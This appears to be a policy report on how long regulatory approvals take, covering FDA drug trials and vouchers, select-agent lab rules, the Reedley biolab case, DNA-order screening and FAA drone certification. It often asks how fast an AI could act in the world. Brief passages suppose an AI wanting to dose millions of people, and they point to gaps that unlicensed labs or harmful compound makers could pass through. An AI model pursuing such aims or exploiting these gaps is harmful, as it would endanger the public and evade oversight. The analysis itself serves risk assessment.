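Before the first human trial, the company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results, its manufacturing details and a plan for the trial. The trial may start 30 days after the FDA receives these papers unless the agency objects, much as someone who gives notice of buying a bank may go ahead if the regulator doesn't object. An ethics committee must also approve the trial, and doctors must run it on people who have agreed to take part. Some countries require less. In Australia, the sponsors of many early trials only have to notify the regulator after an ethics committee has approved the trial.

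Trials usually go through three phases. The trial lengths in this table are the FDA's rough guide, and the other times are its own goals.

| Stage | What happens | Usual length |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before human trials | FDA checks the plan and the animal data | 30 days |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people take the drug, mainly to test safety and dose | Several months |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients take it, to see whether it seems to work | Several months to 2 years |
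| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients take part, usually in a comparison with a placebo or another treatment | 1 to 4 years |
| Filing check | FDA decides whether the sales application is complete enough to review | Up to 60 days |
| Review | FDA decides whether the company may sell the drug | 10 months, or 6 for priority cases |

As with bank charters, the advertised time starts after the company applies. The FDA's ten months run from filing, when it accepts the application, so a company waits about a year after submitting. FactCheck.org's *RFK Jr.'s Muddled Claims on Drug Approval Speed* (2026) calculated an average of 366 days from submission to approval for new drug applications in 2025. A British research centre put the median for 2022 to 2024 at more than 11 months. In 2018 the medians were a little over 10 months for standard reviews and 7.6 months for priority ones.

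Reviews were once much slower. In 1992 Congress set deadlines for them and made companies pay a fee with each application so that the FDA could hire more staff. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who studies drug regulation, and his colleagues found that the average review took more than three years in 1983 and less than one in 2017. But the time from permission to start human trials to approval stayed at about eight years throughout that period, so trials and the gaps between them must have grown by roughly as much as reviews shrank.

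### Waiting for the regulator and waiting for the body

Casgevy, a gene therapy for sickle cell disease, shows how much longer a trial can take than the FDA's review. The FDA says it approved Casgevy for younger children in July 2026, 53 days after filing. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reported that to count as a success in the trial, a child had to go at least 12 months in a row without a severe pain crisis during the two years after the infusion. No child could meet that standard in less than a year.

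Regulators do influence this wait, because they decide what counts as evidence. The FDA approved Casgevy for children aged two to four by extrapolating from older children, without a trial in the youngest group. It approved the cholesterol pill Lipfendra based on blood tests showing that, after 24 weeks, the pill had cut "bad" cholesterol by 56% to 59% more than a placebo, according to its maker, Merck (2026). A trial measuring its effect on heart attacks would have taken years longer.

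For a drug, the formula for what AI could speed up therefore needs another term, B, for the time that treatment and follow-up take:

$$T = R + B + \frac{W}{s}$$

Suppose a drug takes eight years, or 96 months, made up of 13 months waiting for the FDA, 19 months of treatment and follow-up, and 64 months of everything else, such as recruiting patients and writing reports. The 13 months come from the table, but the split of the rest is invented. If AI made everything else instant, the drug would take 32 months, a third as long. If the FDA also finished its final review in 71 days, as it did for one new pill in 2026, the total would fall to about 22 months, including little more than three waiting for the FDA. Recruiting will never be instant, though, because someone has to find, examine and persuade each patient.

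### Vouchers for a two-month review

In June 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced national priority vouchers, which would speed up the review of drugs that served national priorities, such as meeting a health crisis, making medicines in America or lowering prices. The FDA said the vouchers would cut reviews from 10–12 months to one or two. A company with a voucher had to submit its manufacturing data and draft label at least 60 days before the rest of its application. Brookings' *FDA's new Commissioner's National Priority Voucher has lofty goals* put the realistic total at 120 to 150 days, including this early submission period and possible extensions.

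The FDA issued 22 vouchers. For three of the early approvals, we can compare the approval time that officials advertised with two longer measures of it.

| Approval | Days from filing | Days from submission | Days from the voucher's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zongertinib, wider use of a lung cancer drug | 44 | 104 | 112 |
| Tec-Dara, a combination of two approved blood cancer drugs | 55 | 90 | 80 |
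| Orforglipron, a new weight-loss pill | 50 | 71 | 146 |

The FDA first approved zongertinib in 2025, 235 days after submission. The faster review covered only an extension of that approval to patients who had not yet had other treatment. Kesselheim told FactCheck.org that comparing such cases with the average for all drugs was like comparing "apples and gorillas". The first approval under the faster review, in December 2025, brought back an old antibiotic.

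Orforglipron is better evidence, because it was a new molecule. The FDA approved it 294 days before its deadline and called this the fastest approval of a new molecule since 2002, though the drug was probably easier to judge because doctors have used others in its class for two decades. The agency had also approved drugs quickly before then, including the leukaemia drug Gleevec in 72 days in 2001 and an HIV drug in 42 days in 1996, both counted from submission.

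The Center for Science in the Public Interest (2026), or CSPI, a consumer group that opposed the programme, found that the first seven approvals came an average of 102 days after the FDA announced each drug's voucher. One approval came only three days after the voucher, when the review must have been nearly over, and without it the average is 119 days. Both averages include time the companies took to submit their applications, which they could do up to two years after getting a voucher.

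### Late decisions and a rejection

By January 2026 reviewers had delayed four decisions. Reuters, which saw internal documents, reported that the reviewers had planned to decide by 21 November 2025 whether Sanofi could sell its diabetes drug Tzield to more patients. They delayed that decision because of a death they thought was related to the treatment, and they asked Sanofi about a seizure and a case of blood clotting. Zongertinib and orforglipron, both successes in the table, also missed their first target dates.

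The other delayed drug was bitopertin, which Disc Medicine developed for a rare disorder that makes sunlight painful. Reviewers doubted whether the trials had reliably measured how long patients could spend in the sun without pain. They considered basing approval instead on how much the drug reduced the toxic substance that causes the disease. The FDA rejected the drug in February 2026, four months after awarding the voucher, according to BioSpace's *Disc's FDA Rejection Raises Questions About Commissioner's Vouchers*. Investment analysts complained that the agency had first accepted the company's evidence and then changed its mind.

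Eight months later a larger trial succeeded. Patients on bitopertin had 12.2 more hours of pain-free time in light than those on a placebo, and the toxic substance fell by 41.4%, according to the company's summary, as reported in *Bitopertin Meets All Endpoints in Phase 3 APOLLO Trial for EPP* (Smith, 2026). Disc expects a new decision by mid-2027. If the FDA approves the drug then, the rejection will have delayed it by well over a year. The delay doesn't make the rejection a mistake, because nobody had the larger trial's results in February. Most of the extra wait was spent collecting better evidence, and a faster review couldn't have removed it.

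### Safety and political favour

Kesselheim told the Associated Press in January 2026 that the FDA could not do its usual detailed review in one or two months. The agency's drug centre had lost about a fifth of its staff in a year. One person involved in the review of Lilly's pill orforglipron said that chemistry data seemed to be missing and that a senior official had told reviewers they could overlook the rules if the science was sound. Lilly had asked for the filing check to take one week instead of 60 days. The published dates imply that it took 21 days.

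CSPI cites research on drugs approved between 1997 and 2014, in which those on the FDA's older fast routes had a 38% higher rate of later safety changes to their labels than drugs with standard reviews. This is a reason for caution, but it does not show that hurried reviewers missed the problems. Some fast routes also allow smaller trials or indirect measures of benefit, and that alone can cause problems to surface later. The delays to Tzield and bitopertin suggest that at least some reviewers could still say no.

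The political objection has stronger support. Ten of the 22 vouchers went to drugs from companies that had made pricing deals with the White House, according to CSPI. FDA staff told the Associated Press that they had to rush the paperwork for two companies' vouchers so that President Trump could announce them alongside price cuts. In April 2026 he ordered the FDA to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and it awarded three within a week.

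Officials also disagreed about who should decide. The Associated Press reported that two senior FDA officials declined to sign approvals under the programme because they doubted its legality, and that a committee of agency leaders voted on approvals while staff reviewers had no vote. The FDA's programme page, *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, says instead that review teams make independent recommendations and the responsible centre decides in its normal way. But an internal memo in June confirmed that a political appointee had interfered in the Tzield review, according to BioSpace's *FDA's new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many 'uncomfortable'*. By then, Sanofi had reportedly asked to return its voucher.

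Dan Troy, a former chief lawyer of the FDA, thought the commissioner had the power to run reviews this way, but warned that a programme without formal rules could end when the leadership changed. Makary resigned in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. In November Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme, with 12 of the 22 drugs approved, according to BioSpace's *FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*. Companies could still apply, but their applications did not advance. The FDA says the work continues.

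Compass Pathways completed its application for a psilocybin treatment for depression three days before that report. It may now wait the standard 10 to 12 months, though its drug has a separate designation that could earn it a priority review. Even with approval, the company could not start selling the drug immediately, because psilocybin is illegal under federal law. According to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*, the Drug Enforcement Administration and individual states would first have to reclassify it.

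The programme shows that leaders can cut the ten-month review to two or three months if they want a product badly enough. An AI company with a promising drug may therefore get a faster answer if it can offer the government something besides good data. But the programme's short life also shows that such favours last only while the official who granted them is in office.

### Twenty-one days for a Covid-19 vaccine

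Pfizer and BioNTech asked the FDA to authorise their Covid-19 vaccine on 20 November 2020. The FDA agreed on 11 December, 21 days later, after outside advisers had debated the data in public. Britain's regulator, which had been reading results as they came in, authorised the same vaccine on 2 December.

An emergency authorisation is a weaker permission than a full approval. The government must first declare an emergency, and the FDA must then find that the product may be effective and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks. Full approval requires substantial evidence that the product works. Pfizer and BioNTech got full approval for their Covid-19 vaccine in August 2021, about three months after they completed their application.

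The companies saved time before the review as well. They combined the second and third phases into one large trial and made doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. The government had placed a large order, conditional on the vaccine working. About 220 days passed between the first injections of American volunteers in early May and the authorisation, and the FDA's review took up the last three weeks.

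Nobody shortened the parts of the trial that depended on the human body. Volunteers received two doses three weeks apart, and the FDA wanted at least half of them followed for two months after the second dose. Those two periods account for about 81 of the 116 days between the start of the large trial and the request for authorisation. The companies also had to wait for volunteers to catch the virus. Their main result was based on 170 infections, 162 of them among people who had received a placebo, and those infections would have taken longer if the virus had been spreading more slowly.

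Designing the molecule took far less time. Moderna, which made a rival vaccine with similar technology, settled on its design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. A better designer could have saved Moderna at most two days of that year, unless the better design had allowed fewer doses or a smaller trial.

### What a buyer can get

Buying an approved drug involves far less scrutiny than buying a bank or a radio licence. The old and new owners each write to the FDA, and the new owner promises to keep the commitments made in the original application. The FDA does not assess the buyer's character or the source of its money. Antitrust officials can delay a large purchase, usually for 30 days at first, but they are checking for harm to competition.

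The purchase gives the buyer less than a bank charter would. The new owner can sell that drug, made in the approved way, for the approved uses. It can't sell a different molecule under the same approval, and it needs the FDA's consent to change the manufacturing significantly. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other conditions, but the company generally may not promote it for those uses.

A company can also buy a faster review. Since 2007 Congress has let the FDA give a priority review voucher to firms that develop drugs for certain neglected diseases, and later for rare childhood diseases. The holder can sell the voucher or use it to have any later drug reviewed in six months instead of ten. One sold for $350 million in 2015, and most later sales have been near or above $100 million. At $100 million, the buyer pays $25 million for each month saved. Makary's vouchers were not for sale, but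 he valued them at upwards of $100 million too, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (2026).

A newcomer doesn't need its own factory either, because contract manufacturers make drugs for other firms in plants that the FDA inspects. The newcomer still has to name the plant in its application and show that the plant's product is consistent, but it avoids the years it would take to build its own.

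### Who has to wait

A company needs FDA approval to sell a drug lawfully to patients and earn income from those sales, but it doesn't need approval to design a molecule or, generally, to make one in a laboratory. Chemical suppliers synthesise compounds to order for researchers without requiring FDA approval, although illegal drugs, some of their ingredients and dangerous pathogens have separate rules.

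A company that hopes to pay for itself with medicines discovered by AI therefore has to wait, as do the patients who need them. It may find a hundred good candidates in a week, but each needs volunteers, doctors and follow-up, and only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches approval. Running many trials at once would help, but the number of willing patients and hospitals limits this. An AI that wanted to give a substance to millions of people through ordinary medicine would also have to wait, because the substance would first have to go through trials designed to find harm.

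Small firms often earn money from a drug sooner by selling or licensing the rights before its trials are finished, and the buyer then waits for approval. An AI working through a human-run company could do the same, although American patent law recognises only human inventors and a buyer would want laboratory results as well as a design. Early payments are usually much smaller than the income from an approved drug.

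Someone who makes a compound to take it or to harm others, rather than to sell it, has no reason to file anything with the FDA and so hardly has to wait. Websites also sell unapproved weight-loss drugs labelled for research use only, and the FDA sends warning letters to some of the sellers afterwards.

Within the normal health system, suppliers and insurers enforce approval. Wholesalers and pharmacies won't normally stock an unapproved drug, and insurers won't pay for it. A contract manufacturer will also want to see the paperwork before making tablets for patients, but a laboratory has much less reason to ask for it when the order is for a few grams of a research chemical.

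## Working with dangerous pathogens: registered and unregistered laboratories

In the United States, whether a laboratory needs federal permission to keep a dangerous microbe depends mainly on which microbe it is. The federal government publishes a list of several dozen microbes and toxins, called select agents, that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. A laboratory must register before it holds any of them, and the FBI must first vet everyone who will have access. Other pathogens need no general federal licence, so a privately funded laboratory can store them without any federal agency knowing that it exists. A town official in California entered one such laboratory in December 2022.

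### Registering to hold a listed agent

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) run the Federal Select Agent Program together. Congress gave the programme most of its present powers in 2002, the year after someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators.

A laboratory applies to one of the two agencies and names a responsible official, who answers for its compliance and must ensure that every registered area is inspected each year. Under the rules that APHIS (2006) published, the certificate covers only one physical location, specific agents and specific activities, so it resembles a drug approval more than a bank charter. To add a building, an agent or a new kind of work, the laboratory must have the certificate amended. Federal inspectors can visit without warning.

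The FBI vets people through a *security risk assessment*, which the Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* describes as an electronic records check for facts that disqualify someone by statute, such as a serious criminal conviction or being in the country unlawfully. The FBI also checks the organisation unless it is a government body. This test is much narrower than the one the OCC applies to the founders of a bank. The FBI does not judge whether an applicant is a competent microbiologist or has a sensible plan, although the two agencies that run the program look at the laboratory's safety and security arrangements.

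Nobody may have access to an agent before approval. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* says that anyone able to gain possession of an agent has access to it, even if they never touch it. For the agents of greatest concern, the employer must also run a programme that assesses whether staff remain suitable.

The government enforces this licence by controlling supply as well as by punishing violations. A registered laboratory may send a listed agent only to another registered laboratory, and only after the government has authorised the transfer. Someone who knowingly holds a listed agent without registering can go to prison for up to five years.

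### Forty-five days, and a queue in 2003

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) found that the FBI was routinely finishing its checks in 45 days or less, though this figure is old.

The FBI set up its vetting unit in April 2003, and 3,855 applications were waiting by November. Laboratories that already held listed agents would have had to stop work, but the Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2005) reports that the agencies issued provisional certificates and provisional access to applicants whose paperwork had arrived by 12 November. Pending cases fell to 401 by June 2004 and then settled at about 340. A government that suddenly required licences of every laboratory would probably face a similar queue, and might well deal with it in the same way.

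The 45 days cover only one stage of registration. An applicant also needs rooms that can contain the agent, written safety and security plans, and staff who know the work. The agencies may inspect the laboratory before they issue a certificate. A newcomer without a suitable building will spend far longer constructing one than waiting for the FBI.

Buying a registered laboratory avoids having to build one. APHIS says a change in the ownership or control of a registered organisation may require a new FBI check, so a buyer should expect some vetting. This would be lighter than the vetting of a bank's buyer, because no regulator asks whether the purchase makes commercial sense. The certificate would still cover only the activities already listed on it, so a buyer with other plans would have to describe them to the agencies.

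An AI can't be vetted, but it would need people to handle the pathogens. Anyone who handles a listed agent needs approval, whether a person or a program designed the experiment. If the 2005 figure still holds, approving each new recruit would take up to a month and a half, though a laboratory can submit several names together.

### What needs no general licence

Unregistered laboratories must still obey worker-safety law and get a CDC permit to import infectious material. States regulate medical waste and license laboratories that test patients' samples. Laboratories that take federal research money must accept the funder's conditions on safety and on certain risky experiments. But no general federal licence covers unregistered laboratories, and the CDC's manual on laboratory safety is only advisory.

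In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had. In January 2023 it found that the United States "does not conduct oversight of privately funded research" on pathogens outside the list, even when the research might make them more dangerous.

Canada requires licences much more widely than the United States. Under its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, fully in force since December 2015, almost anyone who wants to store or work with a microbe that causes human disease needs a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada, regardless of who funds the work. Only microbes in the lowest of four risk groups are exempt. As in the United States, people who handle the most security-sensitive agents also need a security clearance. The Canadian government therefore has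 a register of laboratories that the American government lacks, though it lists only laboratories that apply for a licence.

### The garden hose in Reedley

Reedley is a farming town of about 26,000 people near Fresno. Jesalyn Harper, its code enforcement officer, noticed a garden hose coming out of the wall of a warehouse that had supposedly stood empty for more than a decade. Inside she found workers in lab coats, about 1,000 laboratory mice, and refrigerators full of vials, some labelled with the names of serious diseases. The fullest account is *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, published in 2023 by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

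The warehouse belonged to the business of Jia Bei Zhu, a Chinese citizen who sold Covid-19 and pregnancy tests through the company Universal Meditech. A Canadian court had ordered him and others to pay 330 million Canadian dollars for stealing cattle-breeding technology, and he was living in California under another name.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | Harper finds the laboratory and alerts the county and the FBI |
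| About February 2023 | FBI tells her it has closed its inquiry |
| 16 March 2023 | Local officials search the building under a warrant |
| 2–4 May 2023 | CDC inspects |
| July 2023 | Local officials and contractors destroy the biological samples |
| 19 October 2023 | Federal agents arrest Zhu |
| 31 January 2026 | Police and the FBI search a house in Las Vegas |
| 5 May 2026 | Jury convicts Zhu of fraud and other offences |
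| 9 November 2026 | State officials remove the last materials from Reedley |

The committee gave no opening date for the Reedley site, but it found that Zhu had earlier run a similar unlicensed facility in Fresno. Universal Meditech was receiving money by June 2017, so the business had existed for at least five and a half years when Harper visited, though the warehouse had probably been in use for a much shorter time. The committee thought that a fire and the threat of eviction had driven Zhu out of Fresno. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Reedley biolab operator convicted* (2026), however, prosecutors said Zhu moved to escape scrutiny after a customer sued over faulty tests and a court ordered an inspection of the Fresno premises.

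### How the agencies responded

The FBI closed its inquiry because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the property. Local officials then turned to the CDC, which they said refused to speak to them and sometimes hung up. The CDC came 47 days after the search under warrant, once Jim Costa, the town's congressman, had intervened.

CDC inspectors read the labels and listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents, none of them select agents, and noted that American laboratories had supplied many of them. Thousands of other vials were unlabelled or had unclear or coded labels. The CDC did not test any samples, even after local officials offered to pay. One of its staff wrote that testing was not urgent because most of what the agency could identify fell outside its authority or was not a serious threat to the public. A CDC official later told the city that the agency had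 no legal power to test such samples, a claim the committee believed was false.

During the clean-up in July, local officials reported a freezer labelled with the name of a select agent, though the containers inside did not carry that name. Nobody had a photograph, and the contractors, following the court's timetable, had destroyed the contents by the time the CDC replied the next morning.

The CDC said it "strongly disputes" the committee's criticism, according to Newsweek. Its behaviour has a certain logic, because its powers over laboratories depend on the list, and it has little to enforce if it has seen no listed agent. But the criticism seems fair on the unlabelled vials, because the CDC could not know what was in them without testing some, and it knew that the city was about to destroy them.

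The committee is less convincing about what the laboratory was for. It found no sign that Universal Meditech was making tests, and concluded that the mice and samples had no clear purpose in a business that relabelled imported tests. Prosecutors said in 2026 that the FDA, the CDC and the FBI had traced the material to a failed attempt to make Covid tests, and that it "did not pose any risk to humans". That would explain why the committee found no sign of production. The committee accepted that the labelled pathogens, leaving aside the disputed freezer, did not fit a weapons programme. Nobody tested the vials, so they can't settle the question.

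### Convicted, but not of running a laboratory

The jury convicted Zhu of selling $3.8 million worth of faulty Chinese tests as American-made and FDA-authorised, distributing misbranded medical devices, and lying to the FDA about who he was. News outlets have wrongly described him as convicted of operating the laboratory, as in KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026). He faces up to 31 years in prison. His sentencing, due in August 2026, was postponed to allow a motion for a new trial, according to ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026), and in October it was postponed again.

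The case against Zhu therefore rests on laws about commerce. Prosecutors would have had much less to charge him with if he had sold nothing. The city found that the company was not registered as a licensed laboratory or a producer of medical waste, and the warehouse broke the building code. Those rules gave local officials grounds to intervene.

The committee wanted Congress to regulate sales of dangerous pathogens and the equipment for working on them, with rules similar to those for certain cold medicines. Buyers of those medicines must show photo identification and sellers must keep a record, because criminals can turn an ingredient into methamphetamine. The committee also proposed a federal regime that would extend to privately funded research. By August 2023, Fresno's city council had already held a first vote on an ordinance to make laboratories more transparent.

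### The house in Las Vegas

Zhu had been in custody for 27 months when police searched a house in Las Vegas that he had offered as security for bail. In a locked garage they found refrigerators, a freezer, laboratory equipment and bottles of unknown liquids. The county sheriff said these looked consistent with the items from Reedley (CBS News, *Bio lab found in Las Vegas*, 2026).

This time federal agents took more than 1,000 samples and sent them to a national forensic laboratory in Maryland. By the verdict in May, officials had not said publicly what the samples contained or what anyone meant to do with them. Until the test results are public, it may be premature to call the garage a biolab. Police arrested the property manager, Ori Solomon, and accused him of improperly disposing of hazardous waste. Federal prosecutors charged him with weapons offences. Zhu has not been charged over the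 house, and his lawyer says he was not involved in any laboratory there.

Police learned of the Las Vegas garage from someone who had worked at the house, according to KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty*. A customer's lawsuit led to the inspection of the Fresno premises, and a hose led to the discovery of the Reedley laboratory. No licensing check found any of the three. The Las Vegas materials apparently sat in a suburb while their alleged owner was in prison and federal agencies already knew about Reedley.

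A Canadian-style licence requirement would have covered the Reedley laboratory, since the CDC placed the labelled agents in risk groups 2 and 3. Zhu ignored the rules that did apply to him and would presumably have ignored this one too. The requirement would still have made a difference if American suppliers had had to check for a licence before selling to him, and it would later have given the FBI and the CDC a clear offence to investigate.

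### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers can order DNA made to specification instead of getting genetic material from another laboratory. The companies that make it are well placed to screen orders before shipping, by comparing them with known dangerous sequences and confirming that the customer has a legitimate reason for the order. Many of the largest makers have done this voluntarily since 2009 through an industry consortium. The US health department has published guidance for them since 2010, but the guidance does not oblige companies to screen.

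In 2024 the White House issued a framework requiring researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that attested to screening, starting in late April 2025. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The order asked for screening that the government could verify, and let agencies bar violators from federal life-science grants for up to five years. It also called for a strategy, within 180 days, on risky research done without federal funding, the gap the auditors had described.

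The 90 days ran out in early August 2025 with no new framework. For researchers and DNA companies, a requirement only days old had become uncertain. The administration still supported screening, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 again called for federally funded institutions to use companies that screen and for enforcement that did not rely on voluntary attestations. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would require the sellers themselves to screen, under rules from the Commerce Department.

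The European Commission took the same approach in December 2025, when it proposed a Biotech Act that would require sellers of the most sensitive synthetic sequences to check orders and customers. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it becomes binding. Britain published screening guidance in October 2024, but it is voluntary.

Requiring sellers to screen orders would be the kind of licence-like control that delays honest buyers least. Most orders pass quickly, and staff have to question only the few that raise a concern. A dishonest buyer might be refused, and the company could then report the buyer's name and order. Neither benefit is reliable while screening is voluntary, because careful companies pay for the screening and lose sales.

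### When a licensed laboratory does the work

A company can also pay a contract laboratory to do its experiments. If the work involves a listed agent, whoever possesses the agent must be registered. The contract laboratory therefore needs a registration certificate that covers the activity, and its staff must have passed the FBI's check. The client doesn't need to register as long as it never holds the agent. Certain experiments need the agencies' specific approval, whoever commissioned them.

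The client therefore waits much less time than a company building its own laboratory, provided the contractor already has permission for the work. But an outsider with professional obligations sees the plan. The responsible official can refuse the work and risks losing a certificate, which makes the laboratory a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense. The laboratory wants the client's money, but unlike an auditor whom the client pays, it faces criminal penalties and inspection if it breaks the rules.

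For unlisted agents, the contractor's duties come from worker-safety law, state rules and its own policies. If the work is federally funded, the funding conditions normally apply to the subcontractor too. The 2025 order also lets agencies treat a researcher's violation as the institution's. When a contractor buys synthetic DNA for a client, the seller should consider the eventual user as well as the buyer, under the health department's 2023 guidance. The guidance is not binding, so the contractor's own questions to its client matter more.

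An AI company that designs biological products through such a laboratory would face these checks as a client. Software can send a well-written order, but the laboratory decides how much to find out about the customer, and for most unlisted work no law specifies what it must ask.

### What experts dispute

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, has told Congress that oversight of dangerous pathogen research should have the force of law, cover every institution whoever funds it, and belong to an agency that does not fund research. Many virologists disagree. Felicia Goodrum and more than 150 colleagues argued in *Virology under the Microscope* (2023) that American oversight is already strict and that broad new restrictions could slow the work that prepares countries for epidemics.

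Both sides are mainly arguing about laboratories that would apply for a licence. A wider licence would certainly delay their work. If the FBI had to check every person who works with any human pathogen, checks could again take many months instead of 45 days, as they did in 2003. Canada's system suggests that a country can license ordinary microbiology without stopping it, partly because Canada requires security clearances only for work with the most sensitive agents.

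A second dispute is about whether controls on materials matter much. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, argued in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that knowledge and tools are spreading so widely that governments should require screening of all DNA orders, to gain time for better detection and protection. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied past state weapons programmes for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), found that they were often held back by poor practical skill, teamwork and management rather than by a lack of money or materials. People acquire these abilities slowly, by working together. If she is right, unlicensed groups face a long delay even without regulation. Her argument is weaker if AI can supply much of the practical advice they need, though reading advice is still different from having done the work.

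The American system delays a law-abiding organisation's work on listed agents by weeks for vetting and probably years for construction, but it hardly delays most other work. An organisation that breaks the law is slowed mainly by suppliers who refuse to sell to it and by the difficulty of the work itself. Detection is a weaker obstacle. The authorities found the Reedley laboratory because an officer thought a hose looked out of place.

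## Flying aircraft and drones for hire

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately licenses the person who flies, the company that sells the flight and the design of the aircraft. A drone pilot can get a certificate within weeks. Joby Aviation, which makes an electric air taxi, applied for approval of its design in 2018 and was still waiting in late 2026. Because none of these licences replaces another, buying a company that flies for hire gives the buyer fewer of the approvals it needs than buying a bank does.

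### From a pilot's certificate to a new aircraft

| Permission | What it allows | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Remote pilot certificate | Flying a drone of up to 55 pounds within sight, for money or not | A few weeks |
| Waiver or exemption | Departing from a particular rule, such as the one on keeping the drone in sight | Roughly 3 to 8 months |
| Air carrier certificate | Carrying other people, or their goods, for pay | 3 to 12 months, after a queue of perhaps 1 to 2 years |
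| Type certificate | Using a new aircraft design in ordinary commercial service | Years |

The rule for small drones, Part 107, dates from 2016, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA rule to allow drone operations beyond visual line of sight*. A remote pilot must be at least 16 and pass a written test and a security check. More than 480,000 people have registered, according to Flying's *FAA Seeks More Feedback on Consequential Drone Rule* (2026). They can work for pay, filming houses or inspecting roofs, but they must keep the drone in sight unless the FAA waives that rule. The FAA gives no fixed time for a decision on a waiver and strongly encourages people to apply 90 days ahead, according to its page *Once I submit my waiver request*.

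A company needs an air carrier certificate under Part 135, the rules for charter and air taxi operators, to fly other people's goods beyond the pilot's sight for pay, because a Part 107 waiver can't cover such flights. According to the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*, every applicant goes through the same five phases, and a drone company also needs an environmental review and an exemption or waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight. By law, the FAA must issue the certificate if it finds that the applicant is equipped and able to operate safely. Unlike the OCC when it reviews a proposed bank, the FAA does not consider whether the business can expect to make a profit.

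Applicants may wait longer for an inspector than the inspection itself takes. In early 2023 more than 700 were waiting for the FAA to take up their cases, according to an article on the site of HAI, a helicopter trade association. That June, *FAA Takes Initial Steps to Reduce Part 135 Certification Backlog* (2023), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, described a "years long backlog". The FAA responded by cutting the paperwork for small, simple operators. Until 2024 it put applicants on the national waiting list as soon as a local office received their application, and many of them weren't ready to begin, according to *FAA Renews Guidance for Operator Certification Process* by the crop-dusting association NAAA. Since January 2024 the FAA has asked applicants for more preparation, under a new process described in its *14 CFR Part 135 Certification Process*.

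The FAA publishes no average wait for certification. V1 Rotate's *FAA Certification FAQ* says the queue is often 12 to 18 months long and a rejected application goes back to the bottom. USAC's *FAA Part 135 Air Carrier Certification* gives two years for the queue, then about three months if the carrier's aircraft have nine or fewer passenger seats, or about 12 months if they have more than 19. Both firms sell help with applications, so they have a reason to make the process sound hard.

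If USAC is right, a small carrier needs about 27 months, and AI that eliminated the last three months would save only a ninth of that time. USAC says it has already used AI and automation to create three certificates for carriers with larger aircraft. If software makes it easy for everyone to prepare a complete application, the queue could even grow, because the same inspectors would have more applications to work through.

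### Wing's certificate and what came after it

Wing, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, delivers small packages by drone. In April 2019 it became the first drone delivery company to hold an air carrier certificate (FAA, 2019).

| Date | Event | Days since the notice |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September 2018 | FAA publishes notice of Wing's request for exemptions | 0 |
| 28 March 2019 | FAA grants exemptions | 181 |
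| 23 April 2019 | FAA announces the air carrier certificate | 207 |
| October 2019 | Wing begins deliveries in Christiansburg, Virginia | About 385 |
| December 2023 | FAA lets Wing fly beyond sight without observers on the ground | About 1,900 |
| 13 August 2026 | FAA completes its environmental review for Houston | 2,876 |

Wing needed the exemptions because Part 135 was written for aircraft with a crew on board. The FAA's notice of the request lists dozens of rules, including those on minimum heights and fuel reserves, which make little sense for a small battery-powered delivery drone. The FAA granted the exemptions on 28 March, according to FreightWaves' *Google drones may soon fly commercially over Virginia*, and issued the certificate 26 days later. The count of days leaves out the time between Wing's filing and the notice, and all of the preparation. Wing had been testing at a site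 in Virginia since autumn 2016, according to WHYY's *FAA certifies Google's Wing drone delivery company to operate as an airline*.

Much of the evidence came from abroad. The FAA cited thousands of safe flights in Australia, where Wing had made more than 3,000 deliveries to customers' homes, according to Wing (2019). A company that needs a safety record before the FAA will let it operate can build one in a country that lets it start sooner. AI could have helped Wing design the drone and write the manuals, but Wing would still have had to make the flights.

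The certificate was like a bank's conditional approval, because Wing could not deliver anywhere until the FAA had approved the particular operation. These approvals, called operations specifications, set out where and how a carrier may fly. In August 2019 the FAA published another request from Wing, to change its exemption so that it could train pilots and other staff. Wing started deliveries two months later, more than a year after the first notice.

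Wing needed further permission each time it expanded. Its own list of approvals includes an environmental assessment for the Dallas area in November 2023 and permission to fly without observers a month later, four years and eight months after it received its certificate. It is still applying city by city. The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* (2026) covers its plan to enter Houston with up to 75 sites.

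The environmental reviews seem to delay projects without stopping them. The FAA has completed more than 20 for drone delivery, and every one found no significant impact. Companies may have dropped or moved their noisiest sites before the FAA reached a finding, and the FAA can use the reviews to require changes such as fewer flights or more distance from an eagle's nest.

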